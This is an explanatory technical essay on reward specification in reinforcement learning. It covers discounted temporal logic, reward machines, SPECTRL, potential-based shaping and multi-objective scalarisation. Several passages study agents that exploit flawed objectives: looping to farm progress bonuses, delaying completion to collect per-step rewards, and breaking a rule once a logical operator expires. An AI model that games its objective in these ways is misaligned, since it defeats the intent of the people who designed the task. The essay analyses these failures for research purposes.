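An agent that mistakes a chance of 0.001 for zero now loses only about 0.01 from its score, so it doesn't need to detect extremely rare failures.

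Yang, Littman and Carbin later proved that every GLTL formula is PAC-learnable, in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023). The proof relies on the fact that once all the operators expire on the same step, later events can't affect the result. The chance of this on any one step is m, the product of the operators' expiry probabilities. If two runs are the same for the first H steps, their scores differ by at most (1 − m)^H, the chance that no such step has occurred. With one operator and an expiry probability of μ = 0.1, this limit falls below 0.01 after 44 steps. With three such operators, it takes about 4,600 steps. A real learner may not need to look that far ahead, but the guarantee becomes much weaker as formulas grow.

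Making a formula learnable can also make it mean something its owner did not intend. With μ = 0.01, a robot told to "never break anything" can behave perfectly for 500 steps, then smash the vase, and still satisfy the formula with probability 0.99, because the operator has almost certainly expired by then. The owner presumably meant the rule to last. In *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023), Alur, Bastani and colleagues propose a related logic in which satisfying a goal later earns less credit and delaying a failure earns more. Their logic also gives this case a score of 0.99. They also criticise GLTL for having "unclear semantics for nesting operators", which matters because the more interesting tasks, such as the taxi and the pendulum, put one operator inside another.

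### From the formula to a reward

GLTL still uses rewards. Littman and colleagues convert each formula into a small MDP, which they call a specification MDP, and combine it with the environment.

The specification MDP for "avoid b until g" has three states: waiting, accepted and rejected. It starts in the waiting state, and each step of the run moves it according to the labels:

| What holds at this step | Next state | Probability |
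|---|---|---|
| g | accepted | 1 |
| b, but not g | rejected | 1 |
| neither | waiting | 1 − μ |
| neither | rejected | μ |

The last row shows the case where the operator expires before the agent has reached the goal. With "always", expiry leads to acceptance, because the agent has kept the condition for as long as it had to. For longer formulas, Littman and colleagues give rules for combining the specification MDPs of the parts into one. For "not", for example, they swap the accepted and rejected states.

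They form the product by pairing each state of the environment with each state of the specification MDP, which gives states such as "beside the table, waiting". Accepted and rejected states end the run. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching an accepted state and 0 otherwise, so its expected total reward equals the probability of satisfying the formula. Any standard method can then find a policy.

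In the example with the table and the trap, a1 leads straight to rejection, so its value is 0. Action a2 succeeds if the agent doesn't slip and the operator doesn't expire. If the operator has two chances to expire on the way, its value is (1 − p)(1 − μ)². With p = 0.3 and μ = 0.05, that is about 0.63. The agent therefore chooses a2 for every p below 1, as the designer wanted. (At one point the paper names a1 as the action that the formula favours, but its own analysis gives a2.)

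The product works where the flat penalty failed because it includes memory. The state now records whether the agent has already entered a bad state, so the first visit can determine the outcome and later visits have no further effect. Reward machines, small automata that track progress through a task, use the same kind of memory.

### The coloured grids

Littman and colleagues demonstrate the method on two small grids with red, green and blue cells. The agent has to reach a red cell without touching a blue one and then go to a green cell:

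(¬blue U red) ∧ F (red ∧ F green)

The agent can move north, south, east or west, with a 0.02 probability of slipping in one of the other three directions. Each grid has 25 states, and its product with the specification MDP has 98.

On the first grid, the best policy goes to red and then to green, and stays well away from cells where a slip could ruin the task. Littman and colleagues point out that this would be hard to achieve with an ordinary reward, because both colours would need a positive reward and the agent might reasonably stop at either.

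On the second grid, blue cells form part of a wall between red and green. The agent goes around the wall to reach red, then walks straight through the blue cells to reach green. The formula allows this because it forbids blue only until the agent has reached red. If blue stood for wet paint that the agent should always avoid, the designer would have chosen the wrong operator. Someone who reads temporal logic would spot the mistake more easily in the formula than in a table of numbers, but the agent would still exploit it.

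The grids show only that the method gives sensible results when the environment is small and the software can compute the best policy. Littman and colleagues didn't test how quickly an agent learns these tasks, or whether people make fewer mistakes with formulas than with rewards. A 98-state product is easy to solve, but each condition added to a formula can multiply the number of states.

### Does the same formula work everywhere?

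"Avoid b until g" doesn't refer to a particular house, so someone has to decide what counts as b and g in each one. Yang and colleagues note in their 2023 paper that a formula that applies to any environment needs a different labelling function for each. The labels are trivial for the coloured grids, but a robot in a real house needs a detector that can recognise a breakage, whether of a vase or a window. As with sorting states into lava, goal and ordinary ground, this work grows as the robot becomes more general, and errors in a detector make the formula wrong too.

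The language in *Do It for HER* (2026) lets designers write conditions directly into the formula, with values for any constants, and a general-purpose logic solver checks whether they hold. Designers therefore don't have to program a separate detector for each condition. They still have to state each condition correctly, and the solver can only use quantities that the system already records.

The expiry probability also depends on the environment. Suppose the robot with the cup can take a two-step route with only a 20 per cent chance of breaking the vase, or a safe route of four steps. Under classical temporal logic, the robot always takes the long route, since it succeeds with probability 1 instead of 0.8. Under GLTL, the two extra steps give the operator two more chances to expire, so the robot takes the long route only if (1 − μ)² is greater than 0.8, which requires μ to be below about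 0.106. If the safe route were ten steps longer than the risky one, μ would have to be below about 0.022.

So a designer who moves the robot to a larger house may have to adjust μ, much as they would have to adjust the penalty or the discount factor with an ordinary reward. GLTL is independent of the environment in the original example because a1 has no chance of success, so an action with any chance is better. When both actions might succeed, the choice between a safer route and a faster one can depend on μ. A very small μ brings the formula closer to its classical meaning, but it also brings back the learning problem. At μ = 0.001, mistaking a failure rate of 0.001 for zero changes the estimated chance of satisfying "always g" from about one half to 1.

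Other attempts to approximate classical LTL involve the same trade-off. Yang and colleagues (2021) note that some methods have settings at which the agent learns exactly the right policy for the original formula. But those settings depend on the environment's transition probabilities, which the designer usually doesn't know.

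## Which tasks cannot be written as a simple reward, and what do stages add?

In Littman's example with the table and the trap, a designer who knew the layout could still write a reward that worked. For some other tasks, even complete knowledge of the environment isn't enough. The standard kind of reward function in reinforcement learning, called Markov, bases the reward for a step only on the current state, the action and the next state. Abel, Dabney, Littman and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks have no suitable reward function of this kind.

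### Three meanings of "task"

To prove that no reward expresses a task, Abel and colleagues needed definitions of a task that don't mention rewards. They used three:

| Meaning of "task" | Household example | What a reward has to do to express it |
|---|---|---|
| A set of acceptable policies | Either way round the vase is fine, and nothing else is | Give every acceptable policy the same value, and every other policy a lower one |
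| An ordering of policies | Careful and quick beats careful and slow, which beats careless | Give the policies values in that order |
| An ordering of trajectories (runs of a fixed length) | A late delivery beats a broken vase | Give the runs returns in that order |

The orderings can be partial, so the designer may leave some pairs unranked. Abel and colleagues included orderings because naming only the best behaviour gives no way to compare the others. For example, "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" doesn't distinguish an agent that never moves from one that walks into a fire, although most designers would care about the difference.

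For all three meanings, Abel and colleagues found environments and tasks for which no Markov reward works.

### Why no reward singles out "always the same way"

Suppose a hospital delivery robot may keep to either side of the corridors but should never switch, so that people can predict where it will be. The acceptable policies are "always left" and "always right".

Suppose also that some reward makes both policies optimal, and that each of them visits every state. Left must then be a best action in every state, because otherwise the robot could get a higher return than "always left" by doing something else in some state. By the same argument, right must be a best action in every state too. But any policy that takes a best action in every state is optimal, so the reward also makes every mixture optimal, including those where the robot goes left in some corridors and right in others.

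It doesn't help to relax the requirement, so that the consistent policies may have different values as long as both beat every mixture. Suppose the robot passes through corridor A, then corridor B, then A again, and so on. Its return is the total it earns in A plus the total it earns in B, so

return(left, left) + return(right, right) = return(left, right) + return(right, left)

because both sides add up the same four totals. If both consistent policies beat both mixtures, the left side would have to be larger.

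The right choice in corridor B depends on what the robot does in corridor A, and a Markov reward for B can't take that into account. Abel and colleagues use an equivalent task in which the agent should take different actions in two states. They show that changing the discount factor or the transition probabilities doesn't help.

Some other counterexamples matter less in practice. In one, the acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one only in a state that the agent never reaches. No reward can distinguish the two, but the agent behaves identically under both.

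### Testing whether a reward exists

If the environment is finite and the designer knows its transition probabilities, a computer can decide whether a suitable reward exists. The value of a policy is

value = Σ (reward for an action in a state) × (expected discounted number of times the policy takes it there)

The environment and the policy determine the expected number of visits to each state, so only the rewards are unknown. "Policy 1 beats policy 2" then becomes a linear inequality, and linear programming can be used to look for rewards that satisfy all the inequalities by the widest possible margin. If no margin above zero is possible, no Markov reward expresses the task. When the task is a set of acceptable policies, they only need to be compared with policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state.

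The test takes polynomial time, so the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. But the input includes the list of policies the designer accepts or ranks, which can be enormous. With 25 states and four actions, as on Littman's coloured grids, there are 4²⁵ policies, or about 10¹⁵. The test also works only if rewards can take any value. If the designer may use only a fixed, finite set of values, such as 0 and 1, the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known.

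Abel and colleagues also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having a single reward that works in all of them, which supports Littman's complaint about environments. Their algorithm can search for a shared reward across a finite list of environments, but only if the designer knows the list.

One experiment tested how common inexpressible tasks are by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. But random sets of policies aren't much like the tasks people want done, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often designers will meet the problem.

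A second experiment used a small grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent slipped 35 per cent of the time. Abel and colleagues chose two very cautious policies as acceptable and used their algorithm to compute a reward. Agents trained on this reward soon learned one of the two policies. Agents trained on the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire settled on slightly different behaviour, even though that reward looks like a natural way to describe the task.

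### When the reward hypothesis holds

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when Sutton's reward hypothesis is true, so that maximising a total reward can express a goal. They start from a designer's preferences between histories, which are records of everything that happens in a run, and between gambles over histories. The hypothesis holds if and only if these preferences meet five conditions:

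| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | The designer can compare any two options, though they may be equally good |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, doesn't change which is better |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B |
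| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the gap between them by a factor γ, from 0 to 1 |

The first four come from the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They guarantee that a single number can represent how good each complete history is. The fifth is new, and it allows that number to be split into a reward for each step:

value of a history = reward for its first step + γ × value of the rest

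Here γ may differ from step to step, which makes the result more general than the usual constant discount.

The corridor task fails the fifth condition. If the robot goes left in corridor A, it should go left in B, and if it goes right in A, it should go right in B. Changing the first turn therefore reverses the designer's preference between the two turns in B, and multiplying by a factor of zero or more can't reverse a preference.

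A designer who wants predictable results may have the same problem. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses another reward of 0 or 1. If the designer dislikes variation enough, the agent should choose whichever number it didn't get, so that the total is always 1. The best choice again depends on the past. Recording the earlier event as part of the state solves the problem in both cases.

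Memory doesn't help when a designer rejects one of the other conditions. Few would reject transitivity, but someone who thinks that certain harms and benefits can't be compared will reject completeness. A designer who sets a limit on average harm will reject independence. Bowling and colleagues show this with a goal that maximises the average of a main score, provided that the average of a second score isn't negative. Take the main score as chores done and the second as safety:

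| Plan | Average chores | Average safety | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | yes |
| B | 1 | −1 | no |
| Even chance of A or C | 0.25 | 0.5 | yes |
| Even chance of B or C | 0.5 | 0 | yes |

Plan C scores 0 for chores and 1 for safety. The designer prefers A to B because the limit rules out B. When each is mixed with C, however, the limit allows the mixture with B, which gets more chores done than the mixture with A, so the preference reverses. No single reward can reproduce this reversal, because mixing in C changes both average returns in the same way.

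Continuity rules out absolute priorities. Suppose a quick delivery is better than a slow one, and a slow one is better than injuring somebody. Continuity then implies that there is some small chance of injury at which a quick delivery with that risk is exactly as good as a slow delivery without it. A designer may refuse any such trade, but the refusal is hard to follow literally, because any robot that moves has some chance of hurting someone. I suspect most designers who ask for an absolute limit want to avoid saying how much risk they would accept. Some researchers respond by keeping several scores instead of one.

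### A machine with stages

A reward machine adds the missing memory in a form that a designer can read. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it as a small automaton that moves between stages as named events happen. One of their examples is an office where an agent has to fetch coffee and deliver it without breaking any decorations. With a plant as the decoration, the machine looks like this:

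| Current stage | What the labelling function detects | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | plant | Failed | 0 |
| No coffee | coffee, but no plant | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee | neither | No coffee | 0 |
| Has coffee | plant | Failed | 0 |
| Has coffee | office, but no plant | Delivered | 1 |
| Has coffee | neither | Has coffee | 0 |

The machine starts in "no coffee", and the run ends at "failed" or "delivered". After each step, the machine follows the matching row to the next stage and gives that row's reward. If the robot enters the office first, nothing happens, because it has no coffee. If it then goes to the coffee machine and back to the office, it receives a reward of 1.

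Entering the office earns 1 on the second visit and 0 on the first, so the reward isn't Markov in the robot's position alone. It becomes Markov when the state also includes the stage. The agent therefore learns on the product of the environment and the machine, as with Littman's specification MDPs. For an office with 100 squares, the product has 200 non-terminal states.

Besides accepting or rejecting a run, reward machines can give rewards along the way. They can also loop, as in a patrol that visits four places repeatedly. In their general form, each stage has its own reward function, so a designer can add an energy penalty that applies at every step.

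A machine also solves the corridor problem. It starts in an "undecided" stage, moves to "left" or "right" after the robot's first choice, and then rewards only steps that match the stage. The two consistent policies now earn the most reward. But the agent still maximises the average of a single total reward, so adding stages doesn't help a designer who rejects completeness, independence or continuity.

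A reward machine has a finite number of stages, so it can store only a limited amount of information about what has happened. The task "Bring back as many cups as you took" cannot be written as a reward machine if the number of cups is unlimited. It can if the limit is five, but the designer has to add stages for the different counts.

### Learning several things from one step

Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the reward function as a black box, and the agent learns what is rewarded by trial and error. But someone had to program the reward function, so Toro Icarte and colleagues see little reason to hide its structure from the learning algorithm. Their main method, counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM), uses each step the agent takes to learn about every stage of the task.

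Suppose the robot enters the office without coffee. The move from the doorway into the office would have been the same if it had been carrying coffee, and the machine's table gives the reward it would have earned. The algorithm can therefore learn from two experiences:

| Stage before the step | Stage after | Reward | What the algorithm learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee (real) | No coffee | 0 | Going to the office is no way to get coffee |
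| Has coffee (imagined) | Delivered | 1 | This is how to finish the job |

When the robot later finds the coffee, it already has experience of how to reach the office. The imagined experiences don't distort learning, because the movement in each of them really happened. With Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, CRM converges to an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The method assumes that the stage doesn't affect how the robot moves. If a full cup makes the robot slower, the environment's own state has to record whether the cup is full.

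Toro Icarte and colleagues also tried a hierarchical method, which learns a separate policy for each change of stage and another policy that chooses between them. It often learned faster at first but ended up behaving worse. For example, the policy for getting coffee goes to the nearest coffee machine, even when another one would make the whole trip shorter, because it learns only to reach its own subgoal.

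In the office, CRM learned to perform four tasks optimally and did much better than ordinary Q-learning on the product. In a harder test, a simulated cheetah-like robot that had to run back and forth between two points averaged nine laps with CRM and about six with the hierarchical method. The ordinary algorithm did no better than chance, even after 30 million steps. But when the robot only had to run forward through a series of checkpoints, the hierarchical method did best and CRM was unreliable. CRM had less experience to reuse in that task, because running towards one checkpoint taught the robot little about reaching the last one.

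### Languages that build the machine

Writing the table by hand gets tedious for long tasks. Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020), in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, describe a tool called SPECTRL that builds a similar machine from a short program. The language has four constructions: achieve a condition, do a task while ensuring a condition, do one task and then another, and do either of two tasks. The coffee task becomes

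(achieve coffee; achieve office) ensuring avoid plant

SPECTRL's machine, called a task monitor, also has registers that store numbers, so the reward can reflect how well the agent met each condition. In one example, a robot has to reach point q and then point p, avoid an obstacle and not run out of fuel. Reaching a point scores 1 minus the distance from it, and avoiding the obstacle scores the robot's smallest distance from it. If a run scores 0.7 for q, 0.9 for p, 0.4 for the obstacle and 2 for fuel, its reward is 0.4, the lowest of the four. The reward is positive only if the robot meets every condition, so plenty of spare fuel can't make up for a collision, as it could in a weighted sum.

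An agent that rarely finishes the task would seldom receive this reward, so SPECTRL also gives partial credit for incomplete runs. A run that gets further through the stages never scores less than one that stopped earlier, and a complete run always scores higher than an incomplete one. This preserves the order of complete runs, which is enough to preserve the best policy when the environment involves no chance, but may not be enough when it does. For example, a guaranteed score of 2.1 is better than an even chance of 1 or 3, which averages 2. Changing the 3 to a 10 keeps the three scores in the same order but raises that average to 5.5, which makes the gamble the better choice.

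Jothimurugan and colleagues tested SPECTRL on seven navigation tasks with up to five destinations in a row, and it learned policies that succeeded at least 97 per cent of the time. Two earlier methods did badly on the three longest tasks, mainly because their policies had no memory. At one point on the map, the right direction depended on whether the robot had already visited another point. SPECTRL without partial credit also did badly on long sequences. The results show that stages and partial credit help, but not whether people make fewer mistakes in this language than with ordinary rewards.

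SPECTRL gives partial credit according to how far a run gets. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) instead describes a monitor that rewards the agent at every step for how nearly it satisfies a temporal logic formula. Each label has a value from 0 to 1 instead of being true or false. For a pole balanced on a cart, the label "balanced" is 1 when the pole is upright and falls to 0 at 0.209 radians, so at 0.1 radians it is about 0.52. Registers keep the lowest value so far for "always" and the highest for "eventually". The number of monitor states grows only in proportion to the formula's length. If the agent breaks a safety rule, the monitor can cancel all its other rewards for the rest of the run.

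Adalat and Belardinelli compared these monitors with true-or-false monitors and with the handwritten rewards that came with 12 standard environments. They measured task completion on a separate scale that the agents couldn't see and averaged it over training. These are seven of the 12:

| Environment | Handwritten reward | True-or-false monitor | Graded monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing up a jointed arm) | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
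| Mountain Car | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |
| Taxi | 71.2% | 46.5% | 52.8% |
| Island Navigation (safety test) | 96.8% | 76.4% | 76.7% |
| Conveyor Belt (safety test) | 61.0% | 27.1% | 28.7% |
| Sokoban (safety test) | 50.2% | 52.0% | 53.2% |

Graded monitors beat true-or-false ones in 11 of the 12 environments, all except Frozen Lake. Monitors specify the task more clearly than a handwritten reward, but the handwritten reward still led to the best learning in nine environments, including two of the three safety tests. Adalat and Belardinelli point out that some handwritten rewards used information that the monitors didn't have.

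Rewarding near-success at every step can also give an agent a reason not to finish, if finishing ends the run. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that gets 0.9 on every step for being almost finished can collect 90 points by never finishing. The results don't show whether any of the agents did this. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes the same risk in rewards written by language models, where repeated bonuses can favour longer runs.

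### Progress rewards that can't be farmed

As the boat race showed, reward shaping can lead an agent to collect rewards for progress without making any. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of progress reward that doesn't change which policy is best. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number for each state that indicates how promising it is, and adds this to the reward for a step from s to s′:

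F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see why it works, add up the extra rewards over a run, discounting later ones as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every later term except the last. After T steps, what remains is

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero wherever a run can end, the first term disappears. In a run that never ends, it shrinks to zero if the potential is bounded, a condition that *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states explicitly. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other form of added reward can change the best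 policy.

Suppose a robot starts three steps from a goal with a reward of 10, and the discount factor is 0.99. A naive bonus adds 1 to the reward for each step towards the goal and nothing for a step away. An alternative bonus uses the negative of the distance to the goal as its potential.

| Behaviour | Goal reward | Naive bonus | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the goal | 9.80 | 2.97 | 3 |
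| Step forward and back forever | 0 | 50.25 | 3 |

With the naive bonus, the robot gets the most reward by never reaching the goal. With the potential-based reward, it gains 1.02 for a step forward and loses 0.97 for a step back. Going round the loop still gains slightly, but the total can never exceed the 3 points the robot would get by going straight to the goal.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested two bonuses based on straight-line distance, one naive and one potential-based, on small grids where an agent had to find the gap in a wall or in a line of lava. With the naive bonus, the agent learned the task in none of the 20 runs and went round in loops in almost every episode. With the potential-based bonus, the final success rate was 97 per cent for the wall and 61 per cent for the lava.

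The choice of potential still matters for learning. Without any progress reward, the agents reached 76 per cent success on the lava task, so the straight-line potential didn't help. That potential ignores obstacles and can lead the agent away from the gap. A potential based on the shortest safe path raised success to 93 per cent.

Shaping can make learning less safe even when it leaves the best policy unchanged. With the straight-line potential, 53 per cent of early training episodes ended in the lava, compared with 23 per cent without shaping. Lava ends the run, so its potential has to be zero, while the potential elsewhere was negative. As a result, stepping into the lava halfway to the goal earned about 0.5 immediately, while the best step forward earned about 0.12. The extra rewards add up to the same total over a whole run whether the agent steps into the lava or moves forward, but an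 agent early in training can't yet take that into account.

The same flaw affects a method that Toro Icarte and colleagues use to compute potentials from a reward machine. In the coffee task with a discount factor of 0.9, the potential is −0.9 before the robot has coffee and −1 afterwards. Stepping on the plant ends the run, which earns the robot an extra 0.9 if it has no coffee and 1 if it does. Reversing the signs would turn this into a penalty, but it would also cancel the reward of 1 for delivering the coffee.

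When agents could see only a small part of the wall task, three of ten runs with the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops. Khabibullaev and Dandekar then tried a related change, adding a constant to the potential. Two of ten runs still failed, while every run without shaping learned the task. The researchers don't know why.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that the potential form made learning only slightly faster on a larger problem, controlling a humanoid robot. But it also made learning much less sensitive to the size of the reward terms, so designers have less need to tune them by trial and error.

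*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that a wrong potential doesn't change which policy is best, though a bad one can slow learning or stop it. Other progress rewards can change the best policy, even if the agent can collect them only once. For example, a large enough one-time bonus for picking up coffee may send a robot to the nearest coffee machine when a different one would get the coffee delivered sooner.

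## How should several objectives be combined into one score?

Stages let a designer put goals in order, but designers also want to pursue several goals at the same time. Scalarisation turns the scores for these goals into one number that the agent can maximise. The same scores can lead to very different behaviour depending on the rule that combines them.

Suppose a household robot has to clean the kitchen and tend the garden, and can earn up to 10 points a day for each. It has three policies to choose from:

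| Policy | Cleaning | Gardening |
|---|---|---|
| Clean all day | 10 | 0 |
| Do both | 4 | 4 |
| Garden all day | 0 | 10 |

The robot gets less done in total when it does both jobs, because it loses time walking back and forth and changing tools. The owner may still prefer that policy, since both jobs need doing every day.

### Weighted sums

The most common rule multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results:

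score = w × cleaning + (1 − w) × gardening

Cleaning all day scores 10w, doing both jobs scores 4, and gardening all day scores 10(1 − w), where w is a number from 0 to 1. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so one of the two single-job policies always scores at least 5, and the robot never does both. As the owner raises w, the robot switches directly from gardening all day to cleaning all day. If doing both earned 6 points for each job, equal weights would select it. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scalar reward is not enough* that this limit is general, because no weights favour a good compromise that lies in a dip between more extreme options.

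Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved more generally that if an ordinary reward function ranks all policies in the same order as a rule for combining components, then some weighted sum of the components does too. Rules based on limits, strict priorities or the worst component therefore have no equivalent reward function, except in trivial cases.

A designer can still get the robot to do both jobs with a single reward. Skalse and Abate note that any policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal for some reward. But the designer would have to work out the policy before writing that reward. Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly because training rarely finds the best one, so the imperfect ones have to be compared too.

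Even when good weights exist, they can be hard to find. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, measured this difficulty in a video-game arena where an agent had to reach a goal. They added up to three requirements: look at a marker 90 per cent of the time, and stay off lava and avoid running out of energy, each 99 per cent of the time. For each requirement they tried seven penalty sizes, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained an agent on every combination.

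| Requirements | Training runs | Runs that met them and did well on the main task |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Many |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

Agents ignored the requirements when the penalties were too low and neglected the goal when the penalties were too high. Roy and colleagues accept that expert knowledge or a better search would help somewhat.

### Limits that set their own weights

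Their alternative is to let the designer state how often an event may happen and leave the weights to the algorithm. The agent maximises its main return, subject to a limit on each cost:

average cost k ≤ limit k

Each cost is 1 on steps where the event happens and 0 on all others, so the average cost is the share of steps on which it happens. A designer can set a limit such as "on lava for at most 1 per cent of steps" without any test runs. With other kinds of cost, researchers have had to train an unconstrained agent first to find the range of values to expect.

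The algorithm gives each limit a weight λ (lambda), known as a Lagrange multiplier, and combines everything into one quantity:

L = main return − Σ λₖ × (average cost k − limit k)

Training adjusts the policy to raise L and adjusts the multipliers at the same time. While the agent exceeds a limit, the multiplier for that limit rises, which increases the penalty for violating it. Once the agent is within the limit, the multiplier falls towards zero, so the agent optimizes mainly for the task. The agent is always learning from a weighted sum, but the training process sets the weights, so nobody has to choose them by hand.

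Suppose the robot's owner wants as much cleaning as possible, with an average gardening score of at least 4. The three policies then have these values:

| Policy | Value of L | At λ = 0.5 | At λ = 1 | At λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean all day | 10 − 4λ | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Do both | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Garden all day | 6λ | 3 | 6 | 12 |

Doing both is never the highest-valued option. The best solution is to choose at random each morning, with a 60 per cent chance of cleaning and a 40 per cent chance of gardening, which averages 6 for cleaning and 4 for gardening. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) explains that a goal with a limit may have only randomised solutions, while an ordinary reward always has a best policy that doesn't randomise.

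If the owner wanted at least 4 points of gardening every day, a limit on the average was the wrong request. The lava limit has the same weakness, because an agent can meet it while spending one run in a hundred entirely on lava, as long as it stays off lava in the others.

Multipliers can also grow too large. Roy and colleagues gave an agent an impossible limit, never touching the ground, for 7.5 million steps and then replaced it with an achievable one. The multiplier grew so large that learning broke down and the agent's performance collapsed. They prevented this by making the multipliers and the weight on the main task add up to 1.

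But when they imposed five limits at once, the agent learned to obey them all and failed completely to reach the goal. When they also required it to reach the goal in 99 per cent of runs, the agent met the limits and did the task. It learned much faster when the multiplier for this requirement could also strengthen the main reward. In a larger world with buildings and uneven ground, the method worked with four limits but took up to 50 million steps.

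The comparison with the weight search isn't quite fair, because each agent with five limits trained for 10 million steps, while each agent in the search trained for only 3 million. But the search's 343 runs used about a billion steps in total and found no suitable weights. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) has since added limits to a training method common for language models.

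Limits are useful when the designer knows how much of something is tolerable, but less so when the designer wants as little of it as possible, because the agent has no reason to reduce it further once it is within the limit. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024), a thesis that includes the work on limits alongside learning from demonstrations and a multi-objective method for designing drugs, concludes that no single approach suits every application.

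### Strict priorities

A designer can instead put the components in order of importance. Policy A beats policy B if

A scores higher on the first component, or they tie on the first and A scores higher on the second

and so on down the list. Researchers call this a lexicographic order, because dictionaries order words the same way. With cleaning first, the household robot cleans all day. More often, designers put safety first.

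*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) gives an example in which some moves carry a 0.1 probability of an accident. The best policy takes the safer direction even when that means giving up a high reward on the other side, and it goes for the higher reward when both directions are equally safe.

They also show which preferences lead to such an order. In 1954 Melvin Hausner proved that a list of numbers in strict order of priority can represent any preferences that satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, even without continuity, the condition that rules out absolute priorities. Shakerinava and colleagues extend this result to rewards that arrive step by step. They then add a "safety first" condition, under which any chance of the unsafe outcome makes a plan worse than every safe plan. Two numbers are then enough, one for the probability of staying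 safe and one for the return.

Exact ties are rare, which is a problem for strict priorities. Suppose the robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking something on a normal day, and can reduce it to 0.999 in 1,000 by doing no chores. If avoiding breakage has strict priority, the robot will do no chores. Some algorithms count near-ties as ties, but the designer then has to decide how large a difference to ignore, which is much like choosing a limit.

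A weighted sum can work like a priority order if the less important component is small enough. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes a reward for AI agents that search for information. It adds a bonus of up to 0.25 for useful search results to an accuracy score between 0 and 1, so a fully correct answer always scores higher than a completely wrong one. But among partly correct answers, a less accurate one can still score higher. An accuracy of 0.5 with the full bonus gives 0.75, which is more than 0.7 with no bonus.

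It is easy to get the order of priority wrong in code. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a language model to propose scientific ideas, using a checklist of five primary criteria, such as feasibility, and several secondary ones, each worth one point. If an idea meets at least four primary criteria, only the primary ones count towards the reward. Otherwise, all of them do. This rule is meant to keep the secondary criteria from diluting the primary ones, but as written it can give a higher reward to an idea that meets fewer primary criteria. An idea that meets all five primary criteria earns 5, while one that meets three primary and three secondary criteria earns 6.

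### The worst component

Another rule scores a policy by its lowest component:

score = min(cleaning, gardening)

Doing both now scores 4 and each extreme scores 0, so the robot does both. SPECTRL combines its conditions by the same rule.

The designer also has to decide whether the rule applies to each run or to the averages over many runs. Ding (2022), in *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making*, explains that researchers treat these as different goals. For a weighted sum they come to the same thing, but for the minimum they don't:

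| Policy | Minimum of the averages | Average of the daily minimums |
|---|---|---|
| Do both every day | 4 | 4 |
| Choose one job at random each day | 5 | 0 |

A robot that maximises the minimum of the averages will leave one job undone every day.

The minimum also ignores everything except the worst component, so a policy that scores 2 and 9 ranks no higher than one that scores 2 and 3. If the robot can't raise its lowest score, perhaps because the garden is under snow, it has no reason to do anything else well. The rule only makes sense if the scores are on comparable scales, so that 4 for cleaning is about as good as 4 for gardening. As Skalse and Abate note, the right action may also depend on what the agent has earned so far. A robot that has done plenty of cleaning should turn to the garden, so it needs some memory of its past rewards.

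### Keeping the scores separate

Designers can also put off the choice until after training. The agent receives a list of rewards, known as a vector, and the algorithm learns a range of policies for someone to choose from. It normally keeps only those that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy is at least as good on every component and better on one. All three of the robot's policies are Pareto-optimal if the robot has to follow the same one every day, so the owner can pick the one that does both.

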